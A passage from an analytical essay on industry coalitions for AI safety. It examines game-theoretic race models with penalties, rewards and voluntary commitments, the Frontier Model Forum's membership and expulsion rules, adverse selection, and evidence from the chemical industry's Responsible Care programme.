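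The small number of AI developers helps in some ways. Companies that know one another can reciprocate, which soil bacteria can't. Each member's contribution also matters more in a small group. LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, modelled agreements on ethical AI research in which a group risks a loss if too few members cooperate. In their model, a member's cooperation changes the result only when the group would otherwise be exactly one cooperator short.

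If at least half of a group must cooperate and each of the others does so with a probability of one half, one member's choice decides the outcome about 38% of the time in a group of five and 18% in a group of twenty. If failure would take half of each member's resources, cooperating is worthwhile if it takes less than about 19% of a member's resources in the smaller group, or about 9% in the larger one. But LaCroix and Mohseni assume that anyone who promises to cooperate does so. Their result is therefore a reason to expect small groups to reach agreements more easily, but it doesn't show that members will keep them.

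When there are few partners, penalizing one also does more harm to whoever imposes the penalty. Noë observes that a large host that expels a small partner usually ends up with only slightly fewer partners, while the small partner may die. A coalition of five that expels one member loses a fifth of its members, and the expelled company may be large enough to manage alone. In the model of plants and fungi by Wyatt and colleagues, natural selection maintains trade only when each individual faces enough competitors of its own kind.

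A partner without competitors can also demand better terms. Hammerstein and Noë describe an experiment with wild vervet monkeys in which researchers enabled one low-ranking female to provide food for her group. The others groomed her more, but the increase shrank once a second female could also provide food. A developer that is the only source of something its peers need could likewise expect them to overlook a broken commitment.

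## Game models of an AI race with penalties and commitments

The formula in the previous section treated a developer's gain from skipping tests as a fixed sum. When developers compete, the gain depends on what their rivals do, because a developer that keeps testing loses much more if its rivals have stopped. Game models of an AI race include this dependence. In one series, The Anh Han of Teesside University and his co-authors have added penalties, rewards and promises to a single basic model.

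These models use evolutionary game theory. Each player in a population follows a fixed strategy and earns payoffs by playing against others, and strategies that earn more become more common. In biology this happens because successful individuals leave more offspring. Among companies, the supposed cause is that players compare results and tend to copy those that did better. Occasionally a player tries another strategy at random, which introduces new ones. The analysis predicts which strategies will be common in the long run, without assuming that anyone thinks ahead.

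### One round of the race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models teams racing to dominate a field through AI. In each round, a team either follows safety precautions at a cost c (SAFE) or skips them (UNSAFE). A safe team advances one step and an unsafe team s steps, where s > 1. The teams share a market benefit b in proportion to their speeds. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) simplifies the payoffs for two teams to those below, which use the papers' numbers, c = 1, b = 4 and s = 1.5.

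| Team plays | Rival plays | Payoff to the team | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | SAFE | −c + b/2 | 1 |
| SAFE | UNSAFE | −c + b/(s + 1) | 0.6 |
| UNSAFE | SAFE | sb/(s + 1) | 2.4 |
| UNSAFE | UNSAFE | b/2 | 2 |

A team earns more by playing UNSAFE, whatever its rival does. Two unsafe teams also earn more than two safe ones, because each team gets half of a market worth 4 either way, and safety only adds a cost. In a single round of this race, the teams therefore have no common interest in safety, unlike the ten strains on a plant in the earlier example, which all did better if all of them fixed nitrogen.

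### The prize and the risk of disaster

The common interest comes from the payoffs over the whole race. The first team to complete W steps wins a prize B, and teams that finish together split it. A team that always plays UNSAFE has a probability p<sub>r</sub> of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, and a team that plays UNSAFE half the time has half that probability.

Han and his co-authors set W at 100 and B at 10,000 and averaged each team's payoff over the rounds played. Two safe teams need 100 rounds and get half the prize each, or 50 per round, plus 1 from the market. Two unsafe teams finish in 67 rounds, so the same half is worth 75 per round, plus 2. An unsafe team racing a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 150 per round, plus 2.4. Multiplying the unsafe payoffs by 1 − p<sub>r</sub> gives these averages:

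| Disaster risk p<sub>r</sub> | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 61.6 | 121.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 51 | 30.8 | 61.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 7.7 | 15.2 | 0.6 |

At a risk of 0.6, two safe teams earn more than two unsafe ones, but either could gain by switching to UNSAFE. At 0.9, neither safe team could gain by switching. At 0.2, both teams earn more by choosing UNSAFE.

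For a large prize, Han and colleagues derived two thresholds for p<sub>r</sub>. Two safe teams earn more than two unsafe teams if p<sub>r</sub> > 1 − 1/s, which is 0.33 here. Imitation favours safety only if p<sub>r</sub> > 1 − 1/(3s), which is 0.78. They call the range between the thresholds the dilemma zone, because teams there come to neglect safety although all of them would earn more by being safe. Above 0.78, safety spreads without penalties. Below 0.33, they regard penalties as over-regulation, since the teams would earn more by taking the risk.

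The 2019 model also includes a chance that someone exposes an unsafe team in a given round, in which case the team earns nothing from that round's market. If only market earnings mattered, exposure in more than about 58% of rounds would make SAFE the better choice whatever the rival did. But exposure doesn't affect the prize, so an unsafe team racing a safe one loses only 2.4 of its 152.4, before allowing for disaster, even if it is exposed in every round. Extending the loss to later rounds makes no difference in a short race either, so a penalty has to affect the prize to deter unsafe teams.

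In a race of a million steps the prize adds only 0.01 per round, so market income decides the outcome and the risk of exposure deters neglect. Reciprocity can also help, with a team starting safe and then copying its rival's last move. This fails in a short race, because an unsafe rival's first-round lead is enough to win the whole prize. In a long race without any exposure, it beats constant neglect once p<sub>r</sub> exceeds 0.25. Two unsafe teams still earn more than two safe ones until p<sub>r</sub> reaches 0.5, so Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking between those two values. A company that earns income from each successive product is closer to the long race than one that expects a single breakthrough to decide the competition.

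More competitors make the dilemma worse in a short race. With N teams, imitation favours safety only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(NH<sub>N</sub>s), where H<sub>N</sub> = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. In an all-safe group, no team would gain by defecting first if the risk is above 1 − 1/(Ns), a threshold that follows from the same payoffs and is shown in the last column of the table.

| Teams in the race | Imitation favours safety above | An all-safe group is stable above |
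|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then takes the prize. Each safe team's share of the prize also shrinks as the group grows, so defecting becomes more tempting. LaCroix and Mohseni's model also favoured small groups, but because each member's choice was more likely to decide the outcome.

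### Slowing a rival down

In 2020 Han and colleagues added teams that play SAFE and, after a rival plays UNSAFE, slow it down. A company might do this by reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to share research. Punishing also slows the punisher. If both teams lose k steps per round, and k is less than s, the race lasts n = (W − k)/(s − k) rounds. With a large prize, punishers then tend to replace unsafe teams if

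(1 − p<sub>r</sub>)(sB/2W + B/n) < B/2W.

The left side is what an unsafe team wins against another unsafe team and against a punisher. The right side is what a punisher wins against another punisher, because it wins nothing against an unsafe team.

| Speed each team loses, k | Punisher's speed | Unsafe team's speed | Punishers spread above a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.72 |
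| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | Below 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

A stronger penalty shrinks the dilemma zone even though it harms both sides equally, and one that stops both teams removes the zone altogether. But the harm to the punisher is extreme. With k = 1, the punisher gives up the race and its precautions reduce its payoff every round, yet the unsafe team still wins, after 198 rounds instead of 67. Punishers spread because they do well against one another, even though punishing itself doesn't benefit them. A party that could change its mind would have good reason to relent, as Weyl and colleagues argued about discipline in symbioses that harms the party imposing it, but strategies in this model are fixed.

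A safe team can gain by punishing an unsafe rival when this slows the safe team a little and the rival a lot. If punishing cuts the safe team's speed from 1 to 0.7 and the unsafe team's from 1.5 to 0.5, the safe team overtakes its rival and wins. This makes the threat credible, but it also lets punishers spread where the risk of disaster is low, which is the over-regulation that Han and colleagues warn about. They acknowledge that firms might slow rivals just to get ahead, but their model allows only safe teams to punish, and only after unsafe behaviour.

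Punishment can also decay. When no team is unsafe, safe teams that never punish earn exactly as much as punishers, so they can replace the punishers by chance. Unsafe teams then do well again until punishers return. Foster and Kokko found a similar problem in hosts that choose their partners.

A team can also reward a safe partner by speeding it up (the gain), for instance by sharing knowledge or staff, while slowing itself down (the cost). Rewarding teams beat unsafe ones if p<sub>r</sub> > 1 − (1 + gain − cost)/(3s), so a gain of 3 steps at a cost of 1.5 lowers the threshold from 0.78 to 0.44. If the gain only equals the cost, the threshold does not move. Rewarders help safe teams replace unsafe ones but remain rare themselves, because a safe team that accepts help and gives none always earns more than they do. Rewards did not suppress risk-taking where the risk was low. Han and colleagues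 therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and penalties when the risk is clearly high.

### Promises that a team can refuse

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han's group confined penalties to teams that had promised to be safe. Before racing, two teams can agree to play SAFE throughout, for a small deduction from their payoffs. If either refuses, there is no agreement, and a team that was willing to sign plays UNSAFE. Some teams sign and comply, some also punish a partner that cheats, and some sign intending to cheat. Others refuse to sign and play either SAFE or UNSAFE.

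The earlier payoffs show why this can work. At a risk of 0.6, a team that refuses to sign will meet an unsafe rival and earn 30.8, while two teams that keep an agreement earn 51 each, less the cost of signing. But at a risk of 0.2, refusing earns 61.6. Signing is therefore worthwhile roughly where both teams earn more by being safe than by neglecting safety. At a risk of 0.6, a team that signs and cheats can still earn 61 from a trusting partner, so the agreement also needs a penalty for breaking it.

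In the simulations, teams that refused to sign agreements and took risks dominated when the risk was low. Signers that punished breaches dominated through the first part of the dilemma zone, and at higher risks safe teams dominated without agreements. Some cheaters survived when punishing harmed the punisher as much as the cheater. An institution that slowed cheaters, such as a government body outside the race, produced similar results, though weaker penalties reduced safety neglect less in the dilemma zone.

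This is the most encouraging result for a safety coalition, but it depends on what happens to teams that refuse to sign. With the same payoffs, a refuser facing a signer that stayed safe anyway would earn 61, more than it would get by signing. So signers have to abandon precautions when the other side won't join. That lowers both teams' payoffs, but it could harm the public far more. The agreements also cover only two teams, and Han's group left agreements among several to later work.

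### Paying regulators to look

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows how bounties for detecting unsafe AI companies can fail. In its model, a government requires AI companies to use private regulators, which can be thorough or lax. Being thorough costs a regulator 1 unit and lets it catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a lax regulator catches nobody. Companies see which kind they face before they act. A company that is caught has to slow to half the speed of a safe one.

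Under a bounty, the regulator receives 1.2 only if it catches an unsafe company. Under a "vigilant incentive", it receives 1.2 by default but loses the money if it misses unsafe behaviour that it should have caught. The table gives a regulator's profit under each scheme.

| What companies do | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
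| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a thorough regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Companies soon learn to behave safely when a thorough regulator is watching, as in the last row. A regulator paid by bounty then has no violations to catch, so it stops investing in oversight and neglect of safety returns. The vigilant incentive instead rewards the regulator for deterrence. But if all companies become safe whether or not they are watched, lax regulators earn more than thorough ones, and some neglect returns.

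The payment has to exceed the cost of thoroughness, but if it is much higher, regulators keep penalising companies in the low-risk zone. With a speed advantage of 1.5 and a fixed 60% chance of detection, a government regulator would eliminate the dilemma zone, but it would also penalise teams where taking risks earned them more. Bova and colleagues think a complete ban is implausible when the offender is a powerful company, and suggest that private regulators could also enforce voluntary agreements.

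### Newer models of agreements and exposure

In *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), the penalty comes from users. Journalists and other commentators can pay to investigate a developer. Users who follow their advice then avoid an unsafe product, and its developer earns nothing. Balabanova's group describe this as a soft form of regulation, but somebody has to make careful reporting worth its cost. Their simulations with language models as players are weaker support, since *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that such models chose more extreme policies than people did in a version of Han's race.

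Other work examines the agreement itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements between two states by how much each would raise a defector's chance of winning the race. Verification should make it harder to build a large lead before the other side responds, though it may make an agreement look easier to break suddenly. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models any number of laboratories that face a common loss from disaster. When there are few laboratories, partners are easy to find and violations easy to see, but each pair must still negotiate what to share, draw up a contract and build a way to check compliance. The cost of these steps makes direct cooperation unprofitable in that model, whereas Han's group represented it as one small fee.

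### A handful of companies instead of a population

Han's simulations usually involve 100 identical players, and those by Bova's group involve 50 companies and 50 regulators. Frontier developers are few and differ in money, chips and customers. Han's formulas for finite populations can be used to test the effect of having few teams, but the models offer little evidence about unequal ones. With five teams that race one another in pairs, the risk above which imitation favours safety rises from 0.78 to 0.85, because an unsafe team in a small group harms a larger share of its competitors.

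The assumption that companies imitate each other is also doubtful. Bova and colleagues concede in a footnote that large companies may look further ahead and copy their peers less. Foresight could help, for example, when there are two teams and the risk is between 0.67 and 0.78. In that range, imitation leads teams to neglect safety, even though neither of two safe teams would gain by defecting. Companies that understood this would need only assurance about each other, not a penalty. Below 0.67, they would need a penalty.

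Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a short version of the race in pairs. Unsafe choices were no less common at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and players' attitudes to risk did not predict them. In later, exploratory analyses, people were more likely to take risks after their opponent had done so. Those who fell behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. The evolutionary model fitted the data best when it assumed that players copied success only weakly and often changed strategy at random. The players were laboratory volunteers, not companies, and could not punish each other or sign agreements, but the results count against thresholds that assume players respond closely to payoffs.

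The modelled penalties are also unrealistically effective. A punisher in the 2020 model sees every unsafe move by the next round and immediately slows the offender by a fixed amount. Real penalties arrive late, and the target can dispute them. *From Firms to Computation* describes penalties that grow with each repeated offence and can fade over time, which leaves room for a first mistake, but they also require a reliable record of who defected.

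The warnings about over-regulation depend on how the models measure welfare. The basic model uses the teams' own average payoff per round, so the same prize counts for 50% more if the race takes 67 rounds instead of 100. If payoffs are totalled over the whole race instead, two safe teams earn 5,100 each and two unsafe teams earn 5,133 each, before accounting for the risk of disaster. Neglecting safety would then be better for the teams only if that risk were below about 0.7%, not 33%. Averaging per round suits companies that go straight from one race to the next, but not a single race for a decisive lead. The effect of punishing a team by delaying it depends on the same choice, because a team that wins late still collects the whole prize.

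The formula 1 − 1/s leaves out harm to people outside the race. Bova and colleagues illustrate their model with language models, supposing a disaster risk around 50% and a fourfold speed advantage, and conclude that private regulators would mostly over-regulate. This is consistent with the formula, under which neglecting safety is preferable up to a risk of 75% at that speed advantage. But they also find that over-regulation stops being an important concern once harm to outsiders is large enough, for example a fifth of the benefit of getting AI sooner. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that many of the most severe risks may fall first on developers and their immediate users. That would give developers a private reason to take care, but it would not make them take the public's losses into account.

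## Membership rules: choosing partners before they join

When Han's group modelled voluntary agreements, any team could sign, including one that intended to cheat. A real coalition can practise partner choice by turning away developers it doesn't trust, and one that does this well will have fewer broken promises to deal with later. Peas choose partners badly because they can't tell at the root whether a strain will fix nitrogen.

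Unlike a new strain at a root, a developer applying to join a coalition has a track record. It has released models, published or omitted test results, and kept or broken earlier promises. The coalition can judge it on that record if the membership rules require the right evidence.

### What the FMF asks for

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets out five requirements, three of them under the heading "Track record of safety".

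| Requirement | What the applicant must provide |
|---|---|
| Frontier capability | Evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale |
| Documentation | A public acknowledgement that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and published guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks |
| Safety review | Evidence of processes that assess models throughout their lifecycle and may delay or suspend their deployment |
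| Research and evaluation | Evidence that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society |
| Contribution | A commitment to take part in FMF activities and help fund its safety work for at least three years |

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has a capability requirement that selects companies whose conduct matters, whether or not they are careful. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer eight months behind the leaders could qualify. The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities. The FMF chose a broad definition to include more companies that could contribute. When Amazon and Meta joined, the FMF required them to show that they were building towards frontier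 models or deploying them, and that they had a record of building safeguards into development. The capability requirement also limits membership to developers, which excludes auditors, insurers and customers.

Outsiders can easily check whether a company meets the documentation requirement, since the acknowledgement and the guidelines have to be public. But a company can publish guidelines and then ignore them.

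The safety review requirement comes closest to the behaviour that matters, which is holding a model back. But the applicant only has to show that its process *may* lead to a delay, so a company that has never delayed a release could meet the requirement. The public cannot judge how strong the evidence was, because it goes to the FMF.

Support for outside research is a loose test, because a company can fund researchers without letting them examine its own models. The four founding members, for example, joined philanthropic donors in setting up and paying for the $12 million AI Safety Fund, to finance research on dangerous capabilities and ways of testing for them. Such research is useful, but paying for it shows little about how a company treats its own tests.

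The commitment to contribute discourages companies that want the association's name without doing its work, but it is unlikely to deter a careless company that is rich. Members' fees fund the Frontier Model Forum, whose *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its operating revenue as $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Six equal shares of the later figure would be $500,000 each, a trivial amount for companies that spend billions of dollars on data centres.

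### Would a careless developer stay away?

A requirement keeps careless developers out only if it is harder for them to meet than for careful ones, as in the screening games of Archetti and colleagues. Suppose membership is worth 5 units to any developer, and publishing guidelines takes 1 unit of effort whether or not the developer follows them. Careful and careless developers would then both join.

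Suppose the coalition requires applicants to submit outside testers' reports on their last three models, each finished before the model's release. A careful developer already has the reports and spends 1 unit submitting them. A careless one has none and would have to delay its next three releases to produce them. If the delays take 8 units, more than membership is worth to it, it stays away. The bobtail squid's light organ screens bacteria in the same way.

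Most of the FMF's requirements are like the published guidelines in this example. They are documents, processes and promises that a careless developer can supply almost as easily as a careful one. The safety review requirement could separate the two if the FMF asked for cases in which a review had changed or delayed a release. A careful developer might have no such case if its models had all passed, so the FMF would also need to see the tests.

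Screening also requires the coalition to commit to its membership criteria before anyone applies. Publishing the criteria helps, but the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) could still relax them for a company whose absence would be embarrassing. A coalition that wants to represent the industry needs the largest developers, so they would be the hardest applicants to refuse.

### Who decides, and who checks again

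The published criteria do not state who decides on an application. An executive director runs the FMF, overseen by an operating board of representatives from the member companies, so the applicant's competitors presumably decide. The 2025 annual report lists one board member from each of the six companies. Four of them worked in policy or public affairs, so they would have to rely on colleagues to judge an applicant's technical evidence.

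FMF members share confidential information about threats and weaknesses, and a company with poor security could leak it. This gives competitors a good reason to be strict about whom they admit. They also have bad reasons, such as keeping a rival away from that information.

The founders of the Frontier Model Forum never had to pass an entry test set by anyone else. In their joint announcement of July 2023, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, they asked future members to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and be willing to contribute. The present criteria are more specific but mention no renewal, expiry date or later review. A member could meet them on joining, disband its review team a year later and still satisfy everything in the published criteria.

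Published frameworks give a partial check on members after they join. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member has published a frontier AI framework. These frameworks identify serious risks, set capability thresholds that call for more scrutiny or safeguards, and describe how the company will test whether a model has reached them. Publication shows that members still meet the documentation requirement, in a more demanding form than the criteria require, but it does not show that they follow the frameworks.

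An outside review was less favourable. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. Its *Wrapping up 2025* reported that companies' practices still fell short of emerging global standards despite their public commitments, and that implementation was uneven in quality. The institute's winter 2025 scorecard put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ahead of the other five companies. Meta, also an FMF member, scored about the same as xAI, a non-member. The grades depend on the group's own criteria and mostly on public information, but they suggest that membership does not guarantee good practice.

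### Who is in and who is out

The *Publications* page of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) records its founding on 26 July 2023 and only one later admission, of Amazon and Meta together, on 20 May 2024. The FMF's executive director named the same six members in June 2026, in testimony to a subcommittee of the US Congress (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). The table compares the dates they joined with the dates of their first published frameworks.

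| Member | Joined the FMF | First published a frontier AI framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2023 (founder) | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | July 2023 (founder) | December 2023 |
| Google | July 2023 (founder) | May 2024 |
| Microsoft | July 2023 (founder) | February 2025 |
| Amazon | May 2024 | February 2025 |
| Meta | May 2024 | February 2025 |

All six companies published their frameworks after joining, so the FMF did not select them for having one. Membership may have encouraged them to publish, since the FMF has worked on the design of such frameworks. But three of the six published in the month when a separate public promise, made in Seoul, was due.

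Later in 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) introduced a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* includes supporting statements from every member except Meta. Meta's missing statement is not evidence that it has left the forum.

Several important developers are outside the FMF. They include the French company Mistral, Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and SpaceX, whose AI business makes the Grok models. Nvidia, which supplies most of the industry's chips and also releases its own models, is also outside. Some of these companies may not want to join, and some may not qualify. Whatever the reason, the FMF's rules have no effect on them.

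Developers outside the FMF can join other bodies or sign other pledges, whose participants only partly overlap. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) names SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as the signatories of a White House accord, who met officials in December 2026. The list does not include Amazon or Microsoft, both FMF members. Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, have backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", but Google and Meta have not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also reportedly planning their own standards authority (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

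If one coalition tightens its entry requirements, a company can sign a less demanding agreement and still tell the public that it has made safety commitments. Strict entry rules are more effective when customers and governments know which memberships are hard to get.

### A pledge without an entry test

Unlike the FMF, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments had no published admission criteria, and companies did not have to show any record of safe conduct to sign. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the list later grew to twenty, with signatories from the United States, China, Europe, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

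The signatories promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They were to publish a safety framework explaining these measures before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

By the 2025 count reported earlier, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a policy. These included all six FMF members but only six of the other fourteen signatories. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, also found twelve companies with published policies in its December 2025 review.

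| Seoul signatories | Published a framework | Had not published |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the FMF | 6 | 0 |
| Other companies | 6 | 8 |

Choosing members carefully could explain the difference, but so could other factors. FMF members are among the richest AI developers, and their staff were already working together on frameworks. Some companies that had not published a framework, such as IBM and Samsung, were not competing to build the most capable models, so their promise mattered less. The FMF's capability requirement would probably have kept several of them out, which would have improved the FMF's record without making any company more careful.

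An open pledge covers developers that a selective club would reject or that would never apply to one, and it creates a public promise that others can judge them by. xAI, for example, was not in the FMF but published a framework after signing in Seoul. An open pledge with a visible deadline can therefore reveal poor performers that a selective club would leave out.

### How a good name attracts poor performers

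Admission rules matter because the companies most eager to join a safety coalition may be the ones with the most to hide. Economists call this adverse selection, which George Akerlof described in his classic 1970 paper on used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, so the average quality falls and the price drops further.

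The same thing can happen to a coalition's reputation. Suppose the public would rate four developers 9, 7, 5 and 3 for safety if each stood alone. If all four join a coalition, the public gives each the average score of 6. The developers rated 9 and 7 leave because membership lowers their scores. The remaining two average 4, so the developer rated 5 leaves too, and only the one rated 3 still wants to be a member.

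A coalition can prevent this by giving members a benefit besides its name, perhaps shared information about attacks. If membership in the example brought another 3 units, the best developer would get 6 + 3 = 9 and have no reason to leave. The coalition could also screen out the developer with a score of 3, or publish how each member performs so that the public would not give them all the same score.

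There is little sign so far that poor performers have crowded into the FMF. Its founders included the companies with the highest scores in the Future of Life Institute's index, and several of the lowest-scoring companies have not joined. But six members and one round of admissions are too few to test the theory. Studies of older industries have covered far more companies.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

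In December 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and the accident damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. In 1988 the industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. To belong to the association, companies had to commit to codes of practice on pollution, plant safety, transport and other matters. They reported their own progress, and for years the programme had no independent certification or explicit penalty for falling short.

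Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. Since 1987, American plants above a certain size have had to report their toxic chemical releases to the government. King and Lenox used these reports through 1996, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. They found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members, and some evidence that members improved more slowly.

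This result has two possible explanations. The programme may have attracted companies that were already less inclined to improve, or companies may have made less effort after they joined. Economists call the first problem hidden characteristics and the second hidden action. Screening companies before they join can solve only the first.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to isolate the programme's own effect in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Because firms chose whether to join, the study used instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect its pollution. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was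 falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equalled roughly four years of progress.

The estimate assumes that the instruments were connected with pollution only through membership, which nobody can fully verify. If the estimate is right, stricter admission rules would not have been enough, because joining itself made members' performance worse. Joining may have had this effect because the programme's good reputation protected members from pressure to improve.

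Industrial accidents, by contrast, fell sharply. In a companion study of 2,963 plants over the same period, the same two economists estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. The codes covered both pollution and accidents. A plausible explanation for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on neighbours. This suggests that a coalition of AI developers without penalties may be better at getting members to protect their models from theft, which directly harms them, than at getting them to prevent misuse that harms strangers.

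### Penalties as a screen

Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003) asked whether penalties affect who joins. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* compared four programmes run by American trade associations, for chemical manufacturers, chemical distributors, textile makers, and forestry and paper companies. Lenox and Nash tested whether heavier polluters were more likely to take part than other companies in the same industry.

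Responsible Care attracted a disproportionate share of the more polluting firms. The forestry and paper association, by contrast, tended to attract cleaner firms. Its threat of expulsion was explicit and credible, because it made its code a condition of membership and removed companies that did not comply. Lenox and Nash concluded that a self-regulation programme without explicit sanctions is likely to suffer from adverse selection.

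The mechanism resembles a screening contract. A careful company expects to keep its promises, so a penalty for breaking them deters it from joining much less than it deters a careless company. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that membership is worth 5 units and expulsion would mean a loss of 20 units in reputation. If a careful company has a 5% chance of expulsion and a careless one has a 50% chance, the careful company's expected loss is 1 unit and the careless company's is 10. Only the careful company gains by joining, even if the association admits anyone who applies.

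Four programmes in different industries are a small sample, and the associations differed in more than their penalties. Forestry companies, for example, also faced campaigns by environmental groups and pressure from large timber buyers, either of which might have encouraged cleaner firms to join. The finding is therefore only suggestive, and it also depends on the penalty being believable.

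## Exclusion: penalising a member that breaks its commitments

The forestry association that Lenox and Nash studied removed companies that broke its code. The FMF has published membership criteria but no procedure for suspending or expelling a company that stops meeting them. Its bylaws may contain one, as the bylaws of non-profits commonly do. But it has never announced a suspension or expulsion, and the six companies it had admitted by 2024 were all still members in June 2026.

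An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a member that abandoned its safety tests would lose its place. Even an explicit rule would deter a member only if expulsion would hurt it and the other members were willing to expel it.

### What an expelled member would lose

Threat information is probably the most valuable thing the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) can withhold. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share it. *FMF Information Sharing* says members can report weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from); attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and who may be behind them; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting without human direction.

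The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had exchanged all these kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks. The FMF had also used the agreement to write guidance on handling prompts that could be used for either research or an attack, and to build datasets for testing models. It plans to share some tools that are too sensitive to publish.

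| What membership brings | Can the FMF withhold it? | What an expelled company could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of new jailbreaks and attacks | Yes, from the day of expulsion | Its own monitoring, security firms, governments |
| Unpublished guidance and test datasets | Yes, except those the company already holds | Its own researchers |
| A seat on the board | Yes | Nothing equivalent |
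| Published best practices | No | The same documents |
| The FMF's name | Yes | Other bodies and pledges |

Expulsion may become an even weaker penalty, because the FMF intends to pilot information sharing with companies that are not members, starting with other frontier developers. An expelled company would still be a frontier developer, so unless the FMF barred it from the pilot, it could lose its board seat but keep receiving warnings. The pilot is still a sensible way to protect the public.

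Expulsion also harms the members that impose it. If each of six members reports to the other five, there are 30 lines of communication, and expelling one member removes ten. Five of those carried information to the expelled company, and five carried information from it. If every line is worth the same, the remaining members together lose as much as the expelled company, although each loses only one of its five sources. They lose more if the expelled company is one of the largest, because a company with more users sees more attacks.

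Excluding a company from shared reports of attacks may harm the public most. Attackers who find a way around one model's safeguards often try it on others, so a company that never hears of the technique stays exposed for longer. The penalty then harms its customers and other people, though it was meant for the company. By contrast, when a pea plant starves a nodule that fixes little nitrogen, it harms only the bacteria inside.

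A coalition could reduce this problem by starting with the benefits that are least dangerous to withhold. It could publish its finding that a member broke a commitment, suspend the member's vote, and then cut off its access to research tools, while still sending it urgent warnings. These graduated penalties would resemble the partial penalties that soybeans impose on middling strains. Threatening them would be more credible than threatening expulsion because the other members would lose little at each step. But a rich company might not be deterred by any of them except the published finding.

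### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been working on a body that might do more. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, who called in July 2026 for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he expected industry to provide most of the money, which would have to be substantial to pay for skilled staff and computing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with the other two companies.

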